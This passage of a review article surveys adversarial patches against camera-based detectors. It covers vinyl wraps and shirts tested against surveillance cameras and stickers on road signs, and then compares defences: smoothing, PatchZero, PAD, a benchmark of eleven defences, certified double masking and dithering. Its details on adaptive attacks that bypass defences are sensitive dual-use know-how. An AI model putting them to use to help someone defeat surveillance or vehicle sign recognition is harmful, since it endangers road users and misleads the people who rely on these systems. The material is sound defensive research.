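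The same outlet's account of Donut Media's video, Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), is much more cautious. Without a wrap, the camera was more than 90% confident that it saw a vehicle. Swearingen says it saves a photograph only at 75% or above. With the bodywork wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect at all. Only when the team wrapped the windows too did the camera fail to trigger. (The pattern left the number plate uncovered, as Bitdefender points out, because obscuring a plate is illegal.)

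A commercial camera did miss the car, but Carscoops doesn't say whether that camera was in service or how many times the team repeated the test. It also reports no trial with a plain wrap. Plain vinyl over the windows might have lowered the camera's confidence too, because windows help make a car recognizable. According to Carscoops, the camera also uses other cues, including the wheels and the car's heat, which a printed pattern on the bodywork doesn't necessarily affect.

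### A shirt tested on its maker's own camera

The artist Simon Weckert designed a "digital camouflage" shirt in response to new police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a subway station in Berlin. Koebler (2026) tried it in person and described the test in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*. A camera connected to a screen drew a box labelled "PERSON" around Koebler. The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of his body and came back when he took it away.

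The camera was Weckert's own and ran YOLO, the family of public detectors he had used to develop the pattern. He chose YOLO because many surveillance cameras use some version of it, but the police don't disclose which software theirs run. He told Koebler he can't claim the shirt works on police cameras. He also plans a new pattern for each new version of YOLO, which suggests he doesn't expect the current one to keep working.

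Koebler's article is a first-hand account of a working demonstration, but it gives no success rate and describes no trial with an ordinary shirt held in the same place. The reporter also held the shirt up instead of wearing it, which keeps the pattern flat and covers more of the arms.

Untested adversarial clothing could harm people who rely on it. VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020) reports that advocates had asked researchers about using such techniques where failure could lead to imprisonment. The researchers thought most published attacks weren't ready for real-world use. Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) still describes adversarial clothing as mostly "security theater" and says there is no reason to trust it without serious testing.

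### What the attackers knew

The Toyota test is weak evidence of what attackers can do without inside knowledge. According to rawveg, Swearingen had taken apart the detector file that Flock ships on its cameras, so he had the weights of at least one part of the target. The team could also see the camera's confidence during the test, which a passing driver can't. Weckert had installed his target himself, so he knew it completely.

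Only the road-sign stickers were tested on a product whose weights and scores the attackers could not see. They worked in two of the 12 combinations of attack and car for stop signs, and in none of the 18 combinations for speed limit signs. An attacker who picked one of the six stop-sign attacks at random, without knowing which of the two cars would come, would have had a one-in-six chance of success.

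An attacker who can try the patches on the same model of car is in a much better position. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented their cars, and testing every sign on one model took a little over two hours. On C2 they found two attacks that worked in every run, without learning anything about its network. An attacker using the same procedure on the other three cars would have learned that none of the patches worked.

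## Do defences force the attacker to know more?

Defences usually force the attacker to know more. A patch made for an undefended network often fails against a defended one, though an attacker who knows the defence can regain part of the effect. Certified defences are the exception, because no patch within the stated limits works on the images their guarantee covers, whatever the attacker knows.

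Researchers call an attack adaptive when the attacker knows the defence and optimises the patch with the defence running. The defence then becomes part of the target network, so the attacker needs to know its design and the weights of any trained network it contains. If a step in the defence has no useful gradient, such as a yes-or-no decision about each pixel, the attacker can use a smooth approximation of that step to compute gradients.

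### Smoothing rough areas

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, built a defence on the observation that patches contain many abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. It measures the roughness g of an image x at each pixel:

g = √( (∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)² )

Here a and b are the horizontal and vertical directions. The defence rescales g to run from 0 to 1, divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15 × 15 pixels, and selects those with an average g above 0.1. It then multiplies each pixel in the selected blocks by 1 − 2.3g, or by zero if that is negative. In these blocks, a pixel with brightness 0.8 and g = 0.2 drops to 0.43, and any pixel with g above 0.44 turns black.

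When LaVAN patches covered 2% of the image, an Inception v3 classified 11% of images correctly without the defence and 71% with it. The defence lowered clean accuracy from 75.6% to 71.1%. An adaptive attack succeeded on 18% of images, compared with 88% without the defence.

The 18% shows only what one attacker achieved. In *Task-agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) cite a 2020 study by Chiang and colleagues as showing that smoothing is ineffective. Zheng and colleagues also found smoothing fairly easy to bypass with smoother patches. An attacker may even bypass it without knowing about the defence. Smoothing hardly affected the printed optimal-transport patches, whose loss already penalised abrupt changes.

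### PatchZero on three tasks

Xu and colleagues propose PatchZero, which uses a segmentation network to identify the pixels in a patch and replaces them with the dataset's average colour. The repaired image then goes to the unchanged target network. The defence needs no estimate of the patch's size, but it relies on patches being highly textured and unlike natural images.

They first trained the patch finder on patches made to fool only the target network. Once it was good at finding these, they switched to patches made to fool both networks and computed new ones at every training step.

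The table shows results against masked PGD, which optimises a separate patch for each image by repeated gradient steps. "Perfect mask" means the defender knows exactly where the patch is. The scores are accuracy in percent, or average precision for detection.

| Task and data | Patch area | Clean, with PatchZero | Attacked, no defence | Attacker unaware of PatchZero | Adaptive attacker | Perfect mask |
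|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, ImageNet | 2% | 81.5 | 14.4 | 80.7 | 55.5 | 81.4 |
| Classification, aerial images | 9% | 92.9 | 3.0 | 87.5 | 81.2 | 87.8 |
| Detection, Pascal VOC | 8% | 48.4 | 6.5 | 41.5 | 35.1 | 43.0 |
| Action recognition, video | at least 5% | 94.6 | 8.4 | – | 81.7 | 91.6 |

(The detection scores are lower than most in earlier sections because they average over stricter overlap thresholds.)

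When the attacker doesn't know about the defence, PatchZero does almost as well as a perfect mask. Knowing the defence helps the attacker most on ImageNet, where accuracy falls by another 25 points. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because ImageNet pictures are so varied. Under a similar adaptive attack on the aerial images, the patch finder still marked 98.8% of the patch's pixels, but the few it missed, mostly at the border, affected accuracy.

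PatchZero is task-agnostic in much the same sense as the carpet-bombing patch. One design works on several tasks, but Xu and colleagues trained the patch finder separately for each task, using patches computed from that task's network. They report no test of a finder trained on one task and used on another. The detection attack could change each pixel by at most 0.3 of the brightness range, a limit that real patches do not have.

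### Training the target itself

A developer can also use adversarial training, which means training the target network on patched images with the correct labels. Xu and colleagues used it as a baseline. On the aerial images, it raised accuracy under an unaware masked PGD attack from 3.0% to 71.8%, but lowered clean accuracy from 92.9% to 83.9%. On Pascal VOC, it raised average precision under attack from 6.5% to only 16.8%.

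The defender must be able to retrain the network and must choose which patches to train on. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that this makes the method impractical for models already in use, since each new kind of attack may require more training. The method also doesn't suit a shared encoder that developers want to keep frozen.

### Patches that look natural

Some attackers use image generators to make patches that look like ordinary pictures, such as a dog, which undermines defences that look for noise. Jing and colleagues tested several defences on photographs of pedestrians, with Faster R-CNN as the detector. The table gives mAP in percent, averaged over three printable patches and six natural-looking ones. SAC, an earlier defence, uses a segmentation network trained on noise-like patches.

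| Defence | Noise-like patch | Printable patches | Natural-looking patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 55.9 | 65.2 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 96.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 82.7 | 66.4 |
| PAD | 96.3 | 87.1 | 83.5 |

SAC located every noise-like patch but at most 1.3% of the patches for five of the six natural-looking designs.

PAD, the defence that Jing and colleagues propose, needs no training on patches. It relies on two signs that part of an image doesn't belong there. One is that a patch has little to do with its surroundings. PAD measures this with the mutual information between neighbouring windows A and B:

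I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the pixel values in A, and H(A | B) is what remains of it once B is known. If A's pixels are black or white equally often, H(A) is 1 bit. If B's pixels always match A's, knowing B removes all the uncertainty and the mutual information is 1 bit. If they are unrelated, it is zero. (As written, the paper's later formulas keep the windows with the highest mutual information, the opposite of what this idea requires, so the formulas probably omit a step.)

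The other sign is a difference in image quality. PAD compresses the picture again as a JPEG and measures how much each area changes, because areas with different histories change by different amounts. It combines the maps for the two signs, keeps roughly the highest fifth of the values, and compares them with the outlines drawn by a general segmentation model. If the kept values cover at least half of an outlined region, PAD paints the region black.

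*NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a detector to find natural-looking adversarial patches. The detector is trained to use the features that make a patch harmful, and at run time it suppresses those that make a patch look natural.

NAPGuard may still depend on familiar scenes. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that NAPGuard's average precision at finding patches was 99.5% on the pedestrian photographs Jing and colleagues used, but only 43% to 58% on four other datasets. It often drew boxes that were too small or missed the patch. In the same study, PAD mistook buildings behind pedestrians for patches.

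### Eleven defences compared

In August 2025, Zheng and colleagues published a benchmark that tests 11 defences under the same conditions. They used 13 attacks on 11 detectors to make 94 kinds of patch, and pasted them into INRIA and COCO photographs to produce 94,000 images. The attacker knew the detector's weights but not the defence. The table ranks the nine defences without certificates by the detector's average precision (%) in detecting people under attacks meant to hide them.

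| Defence | What it looks for | Mean | Lowest | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | areas unlike clean images | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 |
| PAD | areas unlike their surroundings | 76.1 | 41.0 | 32.1 |
| NAPGuard | patches, with a trained detector | 75.9 | 46.9 | 0.46 |
| Local gradient smoothing | rough texture | 71.6 | 29.6 | 0.83 |
| Adyolo | patches, as an extra class in a YOLO detector | 63.1 | 26.6 | 0.06 |
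| SAC | patches, with a trained segmentation network | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.04 |
| Jedi | areas with high entropy | 58.9 | 19.0 | 3.4 |
| Zmask | unusually strong features | 56.7 | 6.4 | 0.42 |
| DIFFender | differences found by a diffusion model | 56.2 | 12.0 | 12.2 |
| No defence | | 30.7 | | |

The means of the top three defences are too close to rank them, but NutNet has the best worst-case result and is much faster than the other two. PAD takes 32 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. The ranking covers only hiding attacks. *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024), which introduced NutNet, warns that most defences don't stop patches that make a detector report an object that isn't there.

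Making a patch look natural weakens it considerably. With no defence, average precision was 71% and 73% under two natural-looking attacks, compared with 34% to 44% under three ordinary ones. SAC hardly changed the results for the natural-looking patches. It weakened the ordinary ones, but they still did more harm, holding average precision to 49% to 59%, so an attacker in this test would have done better to ignore SAC than to disguise the patch. In the tests by Jing and colleagues, natural-looking patches did more harm than ordinary ones once SAC was running, so the better choice depends on the circumstances.

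Zheng and colleagues argue that defences miss natural-looking patches because the patches are unfamiliar, not because they are smoother. Natural-looking patches contained about as much fine detail as the patches they were compared with, but their overall statistics differed. Retraining three defences on the benchmark's patches supports this explanation. SAC's score against one kind of patch left out of the training data rose from 4% to 71%, although Adyolo's rose only from 18% to 22%.

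Kumar and Agarwal found that patch detectors built on VGG16 features were best at recognising patches they had trained on, with accuracies of 97% to 100% on COCO images. Detectors built on features from a vision transformer did better on new patches.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Zheng and colleagues then repeated the comparison with adaptive attacks. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD was largely unaffected. The researchers attribute PAD's resistance to its large segmentation model and its use of differences in meaning, which make it hard to compute useful gradients. DIFFender, last in the main ranking, held up better than NutNet because the randomness of its diffusion model makes the attack hard to optimise.

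These explanations are only moderately reassuring. A gradient that is hard to compute hinders only attacks that use it, and someone may find another method. Smoothing had also looked strong in its first adaptive test.

Jedi and Zmask should be harder to evade because they look for high entropy and unusually strong features, which help a patch work. An attacker who suppresses these properties to escape detection also weakens the patch. But both defences miss many patches even when the attacker doesn't try to evade them, so this advantage is of limited use.

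PAD did much worse in the physical test with 30 printed patches. It removed the patches by painting them black, but it also misidentified people as patches and painted over them. This hid the people from the detector, which was the attacker's goal.

Jing and colleagues had expected differences in image quality to be a weaker sign of a patch in physical attacks, because the camera records the patch and the scene together. PAD must then rely more on how well a region matches its surroundings, and a person may match a plain wall no better than a patch does. In the benchmark's physical test, several defences that had ranked below PAD on digital images outperformed it.

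### A guarantee that does not depend on the attacker

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no patch within certain limits can change the model's answer for a given image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) provides this for image classifiers by covering parts of the image with blank masks. In the basic version, the defender assumes a single square patch, up to a set size, that can be anywhere in the image and contain any pixels.

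The defender first needs a set of masks in which at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. For a patch p pixels wide and masks placed s pixels apart, *PatchCURE* (2023) gives the required mask width as m = p + s − 1. In a row of six pixels with a patch two pixels wide, masks placed two pixels apart must be three wide, and cover pixels 1–3, 3–5 and, at the end of the row, 4–6. At least one mask then covers both pixels of the patch, wherever it is. If the masks were only two pixels wide, covering 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, none would fully cover a patch on pixels 2 and 3.

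The double-masking procedure then works as follows:

1. Apply each mask on its own and classify the result. If all the answers agree, output that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority answer and add every mask in the set to it, one at a time. If all the resulting answers agree, output that answer.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, output the majority answer.

The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. If it does, the procedure can't output a wrong label at any step:

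- At step 1, one of the masks covers the patch completely. The picture is then the same as the clean image with that mask, so the classifier gives the correct answer. The answers therefore can't all agree on a wrong label.
- At step 2, suppose a mask that leaves part of the patch visible gives a wrong minority answer. One of the added masks covers the patch and produces the correct answer, so the answers disagree and the wrong one fails the test.
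- At step 3, suppose the majority is wrong. The mask that covers the patch must then have given a minority answer, the correct one. With the patch covered, every added mask also produces the correct answer, so the procedure would already have output it at step 2.

The argument holds whatever the patch contains, so an attacker who knows the classifier, its weights, the masks and the procedure still can't change the answer.

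Xiang and colleagues use 36 masks, which makes 666 different pairs to check for each test image. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, 62.1% of images pass the check for a square patch covering 2% of the image. Clean accuracy is 83.9%, compared with 84.8% without the defence. The remaining 37.9% of images have no guarantee, though an attack may still fail on many of them. The check needs the true label, so an operator can't tell whether the guarantee applies to a new photograph.

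The defence can certify fewer images when it must allow for a wider range of patches. The certified share falls to 46.1% for a square covering about 8% of the image, and to 20.5% for one covering a quarter. On a sample of 500 images, 63.2% were certified against one square covering 2%, but only 45.8% against two covering 1% each. Allowing any rectangle that covers 1%, instead of only a square, lowered the share from 68.2% to 49.8%. If the real patch is larger than the defender assumed, the proof no longer applies.

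Certification also takes more computation. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a ResNet-50 took 8 minutes to classify 50,000 images without a defence, 12 minutes with PatchZero and 758 minutes with PatchCleanser. But PatchZero's accuracy on ImageNet under an adaptive attack was 55.5%, only slightly more than the 53.0% that PatchCleanser guarantees on a similar ResNet against any attacker. The comparison is approximate because Xu and colleagues used rectangular patches, but it shows that an adaptive attack can remove most of a defence's accuracy advantage over a certified one.

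PatchCleanser applies to classifiers that give one label per image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that give several labels. Detectors need other methods, such as ObjectSeeker, which defends only against hiding attacks. In the benchmark, ObjectSeeker raised YOLOv3's average precision from 32% to 69% against images with one patch, while with NutNet it reached 87%. ObjectSeeker gave Faster R-CNN no protection when Jing and colleagues broke the defence's assumption about the number of patches by putting printable patches on almost every visible pedestrian.

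### Dithering for frozen encoders

Developers who keep a public encoder frozen can still process images before they reach it. In May 2026, Belousov and colleagues tested dithering, an old printing technique, as a defence for such encoders. Dithering reduces each colour channel to a few levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels not yet processed. With three levels, 0, 0.5 and 1, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.5 and the remaining 0.1 goes to those neighbours. Belousov and colleagues then blur the result slightly.

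The table shows scores for a small DINOv2 with three levels and blur, under the strongest of the three attacks tested. All scores are percentages except depth error, where lower is better.

| Task and measure | Clean | Clean, dithered | Attacked | Attacked, dithered | Attacker knows of the dithering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | 94.9 | 90.8 | 0.4 | 79.6 | 77.3 |
| Segmentation, mIoU | 79.3 | 72.1 | 21.3 | 64.6 | 63.2 |
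| Image retrieval, mAP | 84.5 | 77.1 | 0.6 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Depth estimation, error | 0.55 | 0.68 | 4.11 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The defence lowers clean accuracy by 4 points in classification and about 7 points in segmentation and retrieval. Much of the benefit comes from the blur, which on its own gives 69.7% accuracy under attack. Larger encoders lose less clean accuracy. For retrieval with a 300-million-parameter DINOv2, three-level dithering without blur lowered the clean score by only 0.3 points and kept the score under attack at 88.9%.

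All of these attacks used adversarial noise of at most 3/255 per pixel, so the results don't show whether dithering stops patches, and there is reason to doubt that it does. Rounding destroys most of this noise, which is tiny compared with the gap of 0.5 between levels. But an attacker can make a patch entirely from pixels with channel values of 0 and 1, which are already permitted levels and pass through almost unchanged. The blur would still affect fine detail, but Saha and colleagues overcame a blur by including it when they optimised their patch.
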